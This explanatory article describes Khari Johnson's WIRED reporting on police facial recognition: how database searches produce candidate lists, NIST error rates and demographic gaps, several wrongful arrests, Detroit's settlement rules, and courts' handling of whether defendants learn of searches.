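# Khari Johnson's WIRED reporting on facial recognition, policing and government surveillance

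## Who Khari Johnson is and how police search for a face

Khari Johnson is an American journalist who has covered artificial intelligence since 2016. As a senior staff writer at WIRED, a US technology magazine, he wrote about people whom police arrested after face recognition software misidentified them, the software's unseen role in other arrests, and Iran's plan to use it to identify women who break the country's hijab laws. Face recognition software compares pictures of faces and scores how alike they are. Police use it to identify unknown people in photographs or frames of security video.

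Johnson comes from San Diego and edited a local news site in nearby Imperial Beach from 2010 to 2014. In 2016 he became the first hire for a small AI team at VentureBeat, a technology news site, according to a profile by the University of Virginia's Digital Technology for Democracy Lab, where he later held a fellowship. After WIRED he became the first technology reporter at CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, and he works at The Markup, which is part of CalMatters. According to his CalMatters staff biography, *Khari Johnson*, he began with stories about products and profit, then turned to technology's effects on the public because of human rights abuses and imbalances of power. His stated aim is to tell the stories of people whom AI has harmed and to demand accountability. Because he looks for people who were harmed, his cases can establish that a kind of failure happens, but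 not how often.

Four of Johnson's WIRED articles are relevant here. *How Wrongful Arrests Based on AI Derailed 3 Men's Lives* (March 2022) is about three Black men whom police arrested after false matches. *What Happens When Your Social Media Photos End Up in the Hands*, a 2023 newsletter from The Marshall Project, a nonprofit newsroom that covers criminal justice, describes that article and the financial and emotional damage to the men. *The Hidden Role of Facial Recognition Tech in Many Arrests* (Johnson, March 2022) covers the software's role in arrests and the New York Police Department's policy on it. A casebook for a 2026 law course on evidence includes the article. *Iran Says Face Recognition Will ID Women Breaking Hijab Laws* appeared in January 2023. *Face Recognition Software Led to His Arrest. It Was Dead Wrong*, from early 2023, is about a Maryland man named Alonzo Sawyer. The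 account below relies on other publications' descriptions of these articles and on Johnson's later reporting.

### From probe image to witness

A face recognition search compares one person's image with a database of photographs to find similar faces. Police submit a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image. The software finds the face in the picture and converts it into a template, using a neural network trained on very large collections of faces. The template is a string of numbers that should be nearly the same for two photographs of one person and clearly different for photographs of two people.

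The database holds a template for each of its photographs, which may be arrest photos, driver's licence pictures or images that a company has gathered from the internet. Clearview AI, one of the companies that US police use most, claims to have more than 70 billion images, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group.

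In the standard design, the software then compares the probe's template with each stored template, gives every pair a similarity score and sorts the scores. The faces with the highest scores form the candidate list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests this software, cautions in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) against reading the scores as probabilities. Developers choose their own scales. Some run from 0 to 1, some from 0 to 100, and one from 300 to 10,000. So a score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that two photographs show the same person.

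An analyst then compares the candidates with the probe image and either picks one as a possible match or rejects them all. A possible match goes to the detective as an investigative lead, which may direct an inquiry but is not enough to justify an arrest. Police officials usually defend the technology on this ground, as James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, has done, according to The Marshall Project.

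The detective may look for other evidence, such as where the candidate was at the time of the crime. Or the detective may show a witness a photo lineup, a set of photographs, one of which is the suspect's, and ask them to identify the offender. The lineup is rather weak as an independent check, because the software selected that face for its resemblance to the offender in the probe image, and a witness who remembers the offender may well see the same resemblance.

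The analyst is also a weaker check than one might hope. Patrick Grother, a NIST scientist who works on the agency's face recognition tests, treats a police search as a system of an algorithm and a human, each with its own error rate. Grother (2026) reports in *Face Recognition* that software now far outperforms people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when those people are tired, hurried, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group. Trained examiners vary widely, and some are superb, but reviewers given lists of eight candidates sometimes chose the wrong person or missed the right one. People may still be better than software at ruling someone out when a picture is good enough to show a small feature that only one of the faces has.

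### A phone makes one comparison

Police searches for a face work differently from phone unlocking, the form of face recognition most people know. A phone checks the face in front of it against one stored face, and it unlocks if the similarity score passes a fixed threshold. The owner holds the camera close, looks into it and wants it to work. Grother cites Apple's claim that a random stranger would pass its Face ID check about one time in a million, along with its warning that false matches are more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and young children.

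Now give a database search that same error rate. If *f* is the chance that two different people falsely match in one comparison, and the search makes *N* independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With *f* at one in a million:

- a database of 10,000 strangers gives about a 1% chance of a false match;
- a database of one million gives about 63%;
- a database of 12 million makes one all but certain.

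NIST uses this model but notes that some products do not search by comparing faces one at a time, and that some have false alarm rates that barely rise as the database grows. Many products do compare faces one at a time, and for them an error rate that is excellent for unlocking a phone can be too high for searching a database.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner can try again, but a false positive in a database search "puts an incorrect match on a list of candidates that warrant further scrutiny," as Grother said when NIST published a large demographic study in 2019.

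### A hypothetical search for someone who is not there

Suppose a ceiling camera records the face of a man robbing a shop (the case and its numbers are invented). Police search one million arrest photos with software that returns the eight most similar faces. The robber has never been arrested, so his photo is not in the database. The software still scores all one million photos and returns the top eight, with scores of 0.71, 0.69, 0.68 and so on down, even though all eight people are innocent of the robbery.

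The analyst can't tell from the list that the robber isn't in the database. If he were, and the picture were sharp, his photograph might have come first with 0.93, well above the rest. With a blurred picture, it might have scored 0.71 too. The only correct answer is "none of these", but an analyst looking at a ranked row of men who all look somewhat like the robber may be reluctant to give it.

According to NIST, police searches have historically returned a fixed number of candidates, with no minimum score. So if the person is not in the database, the false positive rate is 100%, whichever algorithm the police use, and it takes a human investigation to clear the people on the list.

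The alternative is a threshold, which lets a search come back empty. A strict threshold also discards real offenders whose pictures are poor, and an operator may be able to loosen it. In Grother's sketch of how this works with Clearview's product, an example search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing. The user may then lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8, in place of an empty result that was itself informative.

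Image quality affects both kinds of error. Blur, bad light or a raised hand can make software miss the right person, and a bad picture can also produce a confident match with the wrong one. Grother shows a face only 32 pixels by 24 that scored highly against a larger photograph of somebody else. With a picture that small, the software has only 768 pixels to distinguish one person from everyone else in the database. False matches also become more common as the head turns away from the camera.

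Police want a large database because it is more likely to contain the offender. But it also contains more strangers, so the closest wrong match will tend to look more like the offender and be harder for both the software and the analyst to reject.

### What the official tests show

Grother says a search will succeed 100% of the time if it uses a recent, leading algorithm, the database has a photograph of the person that is not too old, and the probe image has no manipulation or serious quality problems. Even then, he adds caveats about twins, hidden faces and demographic differences. To demonstrate, he put his own 2004 portrait in a database with 12 million other people. Algorithms from 2026 ranked it first when he searched with other pictures of himself, taken between 2003 and 2021, including one in shadow and one in full profile.

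In NIST's tests, the best system in early 2025 searched 1.6 million arrest photos for the person in another arrest photo. It missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches, at a threshold that let through a false match in about one search in 300. The Federation of American Scientists, which summarises these results, reports that misses become more common when the pictures are worse. A leading system's miss rate rose from about one in 500 to about one in 30 when it searched visa photographs for the person in a kiosk photograph. Most security footage is a good deal worse than a kiosk photograph.

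A separate test covers moving people. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same video. The miss rate fell from 24% to 3% in footage from a sports arena, and from 62% to 20% in television news footage, where people often turn away from the camera. A 20% miss rate still means missing one person in five, in a database of only 935 people.

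Error rates differ between demographic groups. Miss rates differ fairly little, and those differences come mostly from the photography. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of poor exposure of dark skin and a camera at the wrong height for a tall person. False match rates differ far more, even with excellent photographs. One likely cause is that developers trained the software on too few faces from some groups, so it is worse at telling people in those groups apart.

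In NIST's most recent published search test, from December 2025, developers' algorithms searched high-quality application photographs against about 728,000 border-crossing images. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that East European women had a false alarm in 0.2% of searches. At the same threshold, the rate for East Asian women reached about 200 times that level, and the rate for West African women about 19 times. But at least one algorithm kept the rate for every group within three times the rate for East European women.

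Part of that spread comes from the database, which held nearly nine times as many East Asian women as West African women and so gave East Asian women more chances of a false match. After NIST adjusted for group size, one algorithm was still about 60 times as likely to confuse two West African women as two East European women, while another was only about four times as likely. With some exceptions, NIST finds more false matches among African and Asian faces, women, the old and the very young.

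The exact ratios may be off, because NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and cameras and labelling errors may differ between countries. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his company sees differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups. He has a commercial interest, but he may also be describing a better algorithm. The direction of the difference is well established, but its size depends heavily on the product. A police force therefore cannot tell how large its problem is without knowing how its own product performed.

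### Why test results are not arrest rates

A false positive rate from these tests is not the chance of a wrongful arrest. One reason is that test photographs are better than crime-scene photographs, but it isn't the only one.

The number of false alarms depends on who police search for and who is in the database, even when the software stays the same. NIST gives a toy example in which a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in ten million. A search for a woman who isn't in the database then gives a false alarm about 20% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man who isn't in it, even though the database holds fewer women than men.

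The human steps matter at least as much. Suppose, in another invented example, that a police force runs 1,000 searches without a threshold and the offender is missing from the database in 400 of them. Those 400 searches return only innocent people, so if analysts pick someone from one list in ten, detectives receive 40 false leads. How many of those leads end in arrest depends on what the detectives do before they ask for a warrant. A laboratory test of the algorithm doesn't measure how often offenders are missing from the database, how often analysts pick the wrong person, or how often false leads end in arrest.

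Nobody has a good count of wrongful arrests involving facial recognition either. The Federation of American Scientists found at least nine documented cases in the United States as of March 2026, most of them arrests of Black people. Clearview's chief executive said in 2023 that US police had run more than a million searches on its platform alone. These figures can't give a meaningful error rate, because a case enters the count only if someone discovers both the error and the search behind it, and police do not always disclose the search.

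## How a mistaken match led to an arrest

The three men in Johnson's March 2022 article were Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Nijeer Parks, and his 2023 article was about Alonzo Sawyer. In all four cases, somebody looked at the software's match and agreed with it before police made the arrest. Many of the details come from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. The ACLU represented Williams and wants governments to ban police use of face recognition, but it draws heavily on police records and sworn testimony from the lawsuits.

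### Robert Williams

A security camera recorded a man stealing watches worth thousands of dollars from Shinola, a shop in Detroit. Detroit police sent a blurry image to the Michigan State Police, whose software compared it with driver's licence photographs and falsely matched it to Williams, according to the ACLU's *Man Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can't Tell Black People Apart*. The ACLU's *Request for Comment on Law Enforcement Agencies' Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), submitted to the US government, cites a state police analyst's testimony that the software's list of possible matches held 486 images.

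Detroit police then put Williams's licence photo in a lineup with five others and showed the lineup to a security guard who worked for the shop, and the guard picked Williams. The guard had seen a surveillance image but not the theft itself, according to The Markup's *These Wrongly Arrested Black Men Say a California Bill Would Let Police*.

In January 2020 police handcuffed Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and their daughters, aged two and five. They held him for nearly 30 hours. During questioning, an officer acknowledged that "the computer must have gotten it wrong." A basic check would have shown that Williams was driving home from work, miles outside Detroit, at the time of the theft.

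Williams sued in 2021. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, he alleged that the detective's omissions had misled the magistrate who issued the warrant, and that Detroit had no face recognition policy when police ran the search. The city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay $300,000 and change its rules, Ed White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

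### Why a lineup can repeat the software's mistake

A witness is useful because they saw something the police did not, but the guard had seen only a picture the police already had. In effect, the guard compared that picture with Williams's licence photo, as the software had already done.

Someone who did see the crime can also pick the wrong man. Suppose, with invented numbers, that witnesses pick the offender 60% of the time when he is in the lineup, and pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police suspected him for a reason unrelated to his face, such as a tip about his car. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent, so it's good evidence. But witnesses will mistakenly pick an innocent man more often if the software selected him because he resembles the offender. If they pick him 40% of the time, a pick is only 1.5 times as likely when the suspect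 is guilty. The witness may be equally confident either way, so the detective can't use that confidence to judge how strong the evidence is.

Philip Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told Michigan Public that police who go straight from a facial recognition search to a lineup have "used a computer to create a rigged lineup" (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court warned that a lineup based on a mistaken match "would leave the witness with no actual perpetrator to choose." Detroit's police chief conceded the same year that going straight from a search to a lineup can taint the lineup (Wessler, *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, 2024).

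### Michael Oliver and automation bias

Oliver's case also began with a poor picture. In May 2019 a man in Detroit snatched somebody's phone, and a detective took a still from the victim's phone footage. The still was distorted and didn't clearly show the man's face, only that he was dark-skinned and wore a red hoodie, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. The software returned Oliver as a possible match, and a witness picked him from a photo lineup. Unlike the guard in Williams's case, this witness had seen the offender clearly.

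Police stopped Oliver on his way to work on 31 July 2019 and jailed him for more than two days. His arms were covered in tattoos, but the offender had none visible. Oliver lost his job, and after that "everything went down the drain," he told WIRED, as quoted by The Marshall Project.

When Oliver sued, the city and the detective argued that an eyewitness identification was enough to justify an arrest, and that a state court had already ruled against Oliver on this question. In March 2024, during settlement talks, they withdrew their request for a ruling without a trial. Oliver received $110,000, and the case closed in August 2024, so the federal court never decided whether a match and a lineup were enough to justify arresting him.

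His lawyer, David Robinson, blamed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence. He told California legislators in 2024 that the detective had done nothing beyond the photo lineup. The detective had a warning that the match was an "investigative lead only", but Robinson said the detective saw the machine as faster and smarter than himself and believed it must be right.

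Robinson's theory is plausible. Automation bias can stop people from looking for more evidence and can override their own doubts. It can also make an analyst assume that the right person must be on the candidate list. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in Parks's lawsuit, cites research by David White and colleagues in which people made errors about half the time when deciding which candidates matched a search image. But Oliver's case can't prove that automation bias influenced the detective, because a detective who simply wanted to close the case quickly might have done the same.

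### Nijeer Parks

In January 2019 a man allegedly took $39 worth of goods from a hotel in Woodbridge, New Jersey. He gave police a fake Tennessee driver's licence and fled in a rental car, nearly hitting an officer. Police photographed the licence with a phone and sent the picture to other agencies. The face was blurry and in heavy shadow, with a stray mark on the forehead. An investigator in New York State altered the picture "a little to get the pixels clear" and ran a facial recognition search.

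The software returned Parks with a similarity score of 594 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The investigator called this a "possible hit" and later testified that 594 was "not a very high number." Woodbridge's lawyers told the court that such scores give the probability of a match, a misreading that NIST warns against.

A Woodbridge detective took half an hour to reply "that's him," according to Reisman, a lawyer at the ACLU of New Jersey. In the warrant application, the "possible hit" became a "high profile comparison", a phrase that appeared nowhere in the search result or the investigator's emails. The detective, who had never seen the shoplifter, also swore that the licence photo and Parks's photo showed the same person. An officer who had seen the shoplifter agreed that it was Parks, but only after learning of the match, and colleagues had shown that officer only one photo.

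Woodbridge police had much better evidence. The shoplifter had left behind a shoe, a water bottle that probably carried his DNA, fingerprints on a glass door, and a receipt in his abandoned car. Police asked for the warrant before the forensic results came back. Parks also had an alibi. Engadget's *Man sues police over a facial recognition-related wrongful arrest* reports that he was sending money from a pharmacy more than 30 miles away at the time.

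Parks went to the police station to clear his name and spent ten days in jail. The prosecution lasted nearly ten months before it failed, and it cost him more than $5,000. He had risked a long sentence because of two earlier drug convictions. "I got lucky," he told CalMatters, referring to the receipt that cleared him. His lawsuit was still pending in June 2024. Humanoid Liability, an unsigned website, lists a $300,000 settlement, but that figure is unconfirmed.

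### Alonzo Sawyer

In March 2022, somebody assaulted a bus driver near Baltimore and stole the driver's phone. Transit police took stills from the security footage and sent them to other agencies. Press writes in *Does AI Lead Police to Ignore Contradictory Evidence?* that the stills showed a slender Black man whose cap and hoodie hid part of his face. An analyst's search pointed to Sawyer.

This time police held no lineup. They asked Sawyer's former parole officer, who said the man in the image looked like Sawyer, and they used this to get a warrant. Police had come to the parole officer with a suspect already in mind, and the stills showed only part of a face. This made the identification less reliable, even though someone who knows the suspect should be a better check than a stranger comparing two photographs.

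Sawyer's wife, Carronne, pointed out that he was taller than the man in the video, had facial hair and gaps between his teeth, and walked with his right foot turned out. He was 54, and she thought the attacker looked young enough to be their son. Police later arrested another man, who was seven inches shorter than Sawyer and 20 years younger, according to Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Pitches In To Help Cops Arrest A Maryland Man*. The parole officer withdrew the identification, but Sawyer had already spent nine days in jail. He does not appear to have sued.

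### Technology, police work or both

Williams says the technology is "racially biased and unreliable" and wants governments to ban it. All four men are Black, which is consistent with the higher false match rates that NIST finds for African faces, though four cases can't show that this difference caused the errors. Without the false matches, police would probably never have connected these men to the crimes. But at least 485 of the 486 faces on Williams's candidate list had to be wrong, unless some were photographs of the same person. Any search that returns so many faces relies on people to reject nearly all of them, no matter how good the algorithm is.

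The police and the industry say people are at fault when they treat a match as proof. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade group, told California legislators that face recognition alone should never lead to a false arrest, and supported a bill that would require corroboration. The California Police Chiefs Association argued that the technology gives officers useful leads. It cited a shooting at a newspaper's headquarters in Maryland and a rape in New York, two cases in which it says face recognition helped identify the perpetrators.

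Parks's case fits this view, since police had physical evidence and didn't wait for the results. Woodbridge had also given its officers no training in face recognition. Reisman, who favours a ban, agrees that automation bias doesn't excuse them. The solved cases show that a lead can be valuable, and police would lose some of these leads under a ban. But we can't tell from two successes how often the searches help, or whether police would have found the same people without them.

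Police also made mistaken arrests long before they had facial recognition software. The Innocence Project, a legal aid organisation, calls eyewitness misidentification the leading factor in wrongful convictions, and in at least one case Clearview's software helped to clear an accused person. So facial recognition should be compared with the investigations police would have run without it.

Williams also says the match "poisoned the investigation." The Detroit cases support this. In each case, police looked for corroboration and got it from a witness, but the software had already influenced whom the witness saw. The parole officer in Sawyer's case may have made a similar mistake. If Williams is right, telling police to corroborate a match won't help much unless the corroboration comes from something other than the suspect's face, such as phone records, fingerprints or an alibi.

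The explanations are compatible, and I expect their importance to vary from case to case. Wessler, the ACLU's deputy director for privacy and technology, lists trust in computers, poor training, pressure to close cases, implicit racism and fallible witnesses among the possible reasons warnings fail, but says "we don't know" which is responsible. Warnings may still protect a police force in court. In 2023 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed a failure-to-train claim by a man named Perryman, partly because the county's manual already said that face recognition could not positively identify anyone.

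### Detroit's new rules

Under the Williams settlement, Detroit police can no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match and a lineup identification. The rules attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) require additional, independent and reliable evidence for an arrest. Police also need independent evidence against a suspect before they hold a photo lineup.

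Only a witness who saw the offender in person may view the lineup, and it may not contain an image from a face recognition search. The officer running the lineup must not know who the suspect is and must show the photographs one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness that police used face recognition. Police may run searches only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, and a second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead.

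These rules would probably have prevented both Detroit arrests. Williams's shoplifting case wouldn't have qualified for a search, and the guard couldn't have viewed a lineup. Oliver's case might have qualified as a robbery, but the detective would have needed other evidence before going to the witness. The second examiner seems a weaker safeguard, because he or she compares the same two faces as the first.

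The court can enforce the settlement for four years, until June 2028, and the police may not propose weaker rules before then. But the settlement binds only Detroit, and it depends on officers and supervisors recognising what counts as independent evidence, which is where the earlier investigations failed.

### Cases since then

In January 2024 the ACLU knew of six wrongful arrests that followed false matches. By April 2026 it had counted 14, according to Yu and Wessler, who write that tainted lineups contributed to at least seven of them. A month earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had found at least nine, so the total depends on the source and method. The ACLU's list leaves out some people who have sued over similar arrests, including Perryman in Minnesota and Harvey Murphy in Texas. Most people on the list are Black, but the more recent additions include white people.

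The list also includes Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025. The victim had described a delivery man who weighed about 160 pounds. Williams weighed 230 pounds and was eight inches taller than the suspect. These differences should have ruled him out, but a picture of a face doesn't show height or weight. Like the suspect, Williams was Black, had a thick beard and moustache, and wore his hair in braids. He spent more than two days in jail, according to a New York Times report that FlowingData quotes.

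Other people were arrested for crimes in states where they did not live. In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. She spent six months in detention over bank thefts and is suing for $10 million, ABC News reported in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man who had never been to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail over thefts there. In May 2025 he accepted $200,000 from the sheriff's office, which admitted no fault. One of its deputy chiefs had written in 2023 that face recognition was meant to provide leads, not grounds for arrest, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication.

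Florida police arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024. He lived five hours from the restaurant where the suspect was a regular customer. Police didn't tell the court that an employee had called the suspect a regular, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition Match*. Another employee, or perhaps the same one, had picked Dillon from a lineup.

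Courts have treated these arrests differently. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023, after a facial recognition match and a lineup. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. In 2025, Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer, though she called the arrest and the roughly ten hours Woodruff spent in jail "troubling for many reasons," as Insurance Journal reported in *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

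In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit go ahead. Police had arrested Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and he later showed that he had not been at the bank. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," and refused to give the detective immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). This is a clear rule for arrests based only on a software match, but it may do less for people like Woodruff and Oliver, because police can point to a witness who also identified them.

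### Why the cases don't give an error rate

It would be more useful to count how many of the arrests that followed a match were of the wrong person than to divide the 14 known arrests by Clearview's million-plus searches. That division would not give an error rate, because Clearview's figure covers one company and stops in 2023, while the 14 arrests extend to 2025 and involve other companies' software, including the product that Michigan police used for Williams. Most searches may also not lead to an arrest.

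Nobody has either number for the whole country. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, thinks California has almost certainly had false arrests that the public never heard about, partly because such cases often settle out of court. Cases can also take years to emerge. Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list, was living in Oklahoma when police arrested her in 2021 over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. She spent six months in jail. The ACLU did not take up her case publicly until 2026.

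Detroit's settlement required police to audit every case between February 2017 and August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a face recognition lead, and to check whether independent evidence supported it. They had to notify prosecutors of any case that lacked such evidence. This kind of audit can show how often police relied on a match and a lineup alone, but it would not give the rate of wrongful arrests, because some people arrested on weak evidence are guilty and some arrested on stronger evidence are innocent.

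## Why defendants may not learn that face recognition was used

Johnson wrote in March 2022 that defendants may never learn that police found them with a face recognition search. In US courts, a party that wants to use the results of a scientific technique normally has to call an expert to explain it, and the other side can question whether the technique works. Face recognition searches have mostly not been tested this way, because prosecutors rarely offer the results as evidence.

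### How the search drops out of the case

In *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), Nathan Rouse, who teaches at New York University's law school, describes a process he calls "witness-washing". Face recognition software suggests a person, and an officer puts that person's photograph in a lineup. A witness picks the photograph, and prosecutors then tell the court about the witness's choice but do not mention the software.

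The use of face recognition can stay hidden without anyone lying. The witness may sincerely recognise the face, and the prosecutor may not know that police ran a search. The case then looks like any other eyewitness case, so the defence lawyer asks about the lighting and the witness's eyesight rather than the quality of the probe image or who else was on the candidate list.

Rouse thinks prosecutors have presented tens or hundreds of thousands of cases this way. The estimate is hard to narrow because the practice leaves so little trace in court files. US police began using the technology to identify suspects in 2001. By May 2025, Rouse had counted only three decisions in which appeal courts examined it, and the courts didn't judge its reliability in any of them.

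Police paperwork may not disclose a face recognition search either, as Clare Garvie explained in a 2023 article for the NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers. A warrant application may leave out the search or refer to it only by the name of a company or database. Garvie suggests that lawyers ask about face recognition whenever identity is in dispute and police had a picture of the offender, so that prosecutors must either hand over the records or deny that a search took place. The records may not exist, though, because few police agencies, if any, had rules for keeping them.

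### What police records show

The best evidence on how often police fail to disclose face recognition comes from *The Washington Post*, which in 2024 obtained records from police departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years. Arrest reports and interviews showed that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. Some officers wrote that they had made an arrest "by utilization of investigative databases", and some departments encouraged officers to hide or play down their use of the technology.

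Miami police ran 2,500 face recognition searches over four years, in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. The authorities told only 7% of these people about the search, or about 13 people if the figure covers everyone arrested. Assistant chief Armando Aguilar said Miami was revising its policy to require disclosure in every case.

The records aren't a random sample. Departments that handed over their files may well be more open than those that didn't, and Miami's 7% may not hold elsewhere. Still, it is hard to see all of the nondisclosure as accidental when some departments encouraged it.

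### Lynch v. State

In September 2015 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, sold $50 worth of crack cocaine to two undercover detectives and told them his name was Midnight. One detective pretended to take a call on an old mobile phone and photographed him from an awkward angle. Some of the pictures were blurry. The detectives didn't recognise the man, so they sent the pictures to a crime analyst at the sheriff's office.

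The analyst searched county arrest photos with a system that police across Florida share. It returned several possible matches, none with more than one star of confidence. The analyst did not know how many stars the system could give, and so could not tell how weak a one-star match was. The analyst explained that the first result was not always the best one, but sent the detectives only the first result, Willie Lynch, along with his criminal history. These details come from the *Amici Curiae Brief of American Civil Liberties Union* (2019). The ACLU and four other groups filed the brief in support of Lynch, but it cites the court record for each detail.

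Lynch's lawyers learned of the search eight days before the final pretrial hearing. Prosecutors never gave them the photographs of the other candidates (four, according to Criminal Legal News). One prosecutor doubted that the system was reliable enough to use as evidence. At trial, the case rested on the detectives, who said they recognised Lynch. He said they had the wrong man. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to eight years in prison.

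On appeal, Lynch relied on *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 US Supreme Court decision that requires prosecutors to give the defence material evidence that favours the accused. To prove that the photographs were material, Lynch had to show a reasonable probability that the trial would have ended differently if his lawyers had had them. In 2018 a Florida appeals court ruled that he had failed, because he could not show that the other candidates resembled him. The judges also pointed out that his former lawyer had been reluctant to call the analyst as a witness, Biometric Update reported. Florida's Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

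But Lynch had never seen the photographs. Goldberg (2021) points out in *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?* that the police had them and the State refused to hand them over. In effect, the court held it against Lynch that he couldn't describe evidence the State was withholding.

A stronger point against Lynch is that the detectives had met the dealer face to face, so the other photographs might not have changed the jury's mind. But the analyst had sent them one man's photograph with his criminal record attached, which is a poor test of memory. We can't know how much the other photographs would have helped Lynch without seeing them.

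### Are the other candidates Brady material?

The ACLU's brief compares the software to a witness who picks Lynch from a lineup but says that some of the other men also look like the dealer. Prosecutors would have to tell the defence what that witness said, and the groups argue that a candidate list is the same kind of information. Garvie makes a similar argument and adds that details of a search, such as edits to the probe image or an untrained analyst, can also undermine an identification.

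Finding a look-alike can change the outcome of a case. Rouse describes the case of Richard Jones, whom a jury convicted of robbery after a witness identified him. Other prisoners kept telling Jones he looked just like another man they knew. When lawyers found that man and showed the witness photographs of both, the witness could not tell them apart. Jones went free after nearly two decades in prison.

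The comparison with a witness isn't exact, though. A witness who says that several men look like the offender is expressing doubt, whereas software that always returns ten candidates will list look-alikes even when the police have the right man. The existence of other candidates therefore proves little, and their value to the defence depends on who they are. A candidate who lived near the scene and had the offender's tattoo would be a plausible alternative suspect, but one who was in prison on the day of the crime would not.

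Prosecutors reply that a search only produces a lead and never becomes evidence at trial. A Maryland appeals court accepted this argument in *Geiger v. State* (2017), in a passage Rouse quotes. "Reliability does not matter," the court wrote, because the computer's identification is "simply a guide to put the investigator on the right track."

This argument has some merit. Police follow up all kinds of unreliable tips, and Garvie notes that some departments have used psychics. If a face recognition search leads detectives to a man who has the stolen goods at home and whose fingerprints are at the scene, that evidence is just as strong however they found him.

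But the reply fails when the later evidence is a witness's pick from a lineup, which may only repeat the software's mistake, as in the Detroit cases. The jury then can't decide how far to trust the witness without knowing how the defendant came to be in the lineup. The defendant also disputes that the police had the right man.

Disclosure does intrude on the privacy of the other people on the list, most or all of whom are innocent. A judge can limit the intrusion by reviewing the list in private first or by restricting who may see it.

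### New Jersey's answer

In November 2019 a gunman hit a shop worker with his pistol in West New York, New Jersey, and took $8,950. A state investigator searched for his face, found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Instead, local detectives sent the security video to the New York Police Department, where a detective took a still from it and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The worker and the shop's manager then picked Arteaga from separate lineups. The manager had not been there during the robbery but thought she remembered the man from an earlier visit.

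Arteaga's lawyer asked for 13 items, including the software's name, error rates and source code, any edits to the probe image and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors handed over the search report and the top ten candidates with their scores, material that Lynch never got. The trial judge refused the rest. She reasoned that the software had merely produced a photograph that resembled the robber, and that the witnesses had provided the grounds for the arrest.

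In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed her decision. The judges held that Arteaga needed the material to challenge the witnesses and the investigation, and perhaps to point to another suspect. Prosecutors objected that its value to him was speculative. The judges answered that nobody could know its value without seeing it, so prosecutors had to produce it. The Florida court had ruled against the defendant when faced with the same uncertainty. New Jersey's approach seems fairer, since prosecutors can get the records much more easily. However, the judges did not throw out the two identifications, so a jury could still have heard them.

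Arteaga's case never reached a jury. Prosecutors said they couldn't provide details of the face recognition search, largely because it had taken place in another state. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so he could go home to his children, according to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024). He had always denied the robbery, and a plea made under that pressure doesn't settle whether he did it. Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office said other prosecutors were also ignoring the appeals court's ruling. They were telling defence lawyers to subpoena the information themselves, she said, although the court had expressly rejected that answer.

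In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court partly narrowed the ruling in the murder case against Tybear Miles. His case was a harder test of the argument about leads because police had a tip before they ran the search. An informant watched street video from shortly before the shooting, recognised a man known as Fat Daddy and gave police his Instagram username. Police searched with his profile picture. Prosecutors argued that the tip would have led them to Miles anyway. But no witness had identified him as the gunman, and he ranked only eighth out of ten in one of the two searches, though photographs of him took the top five places in the other.

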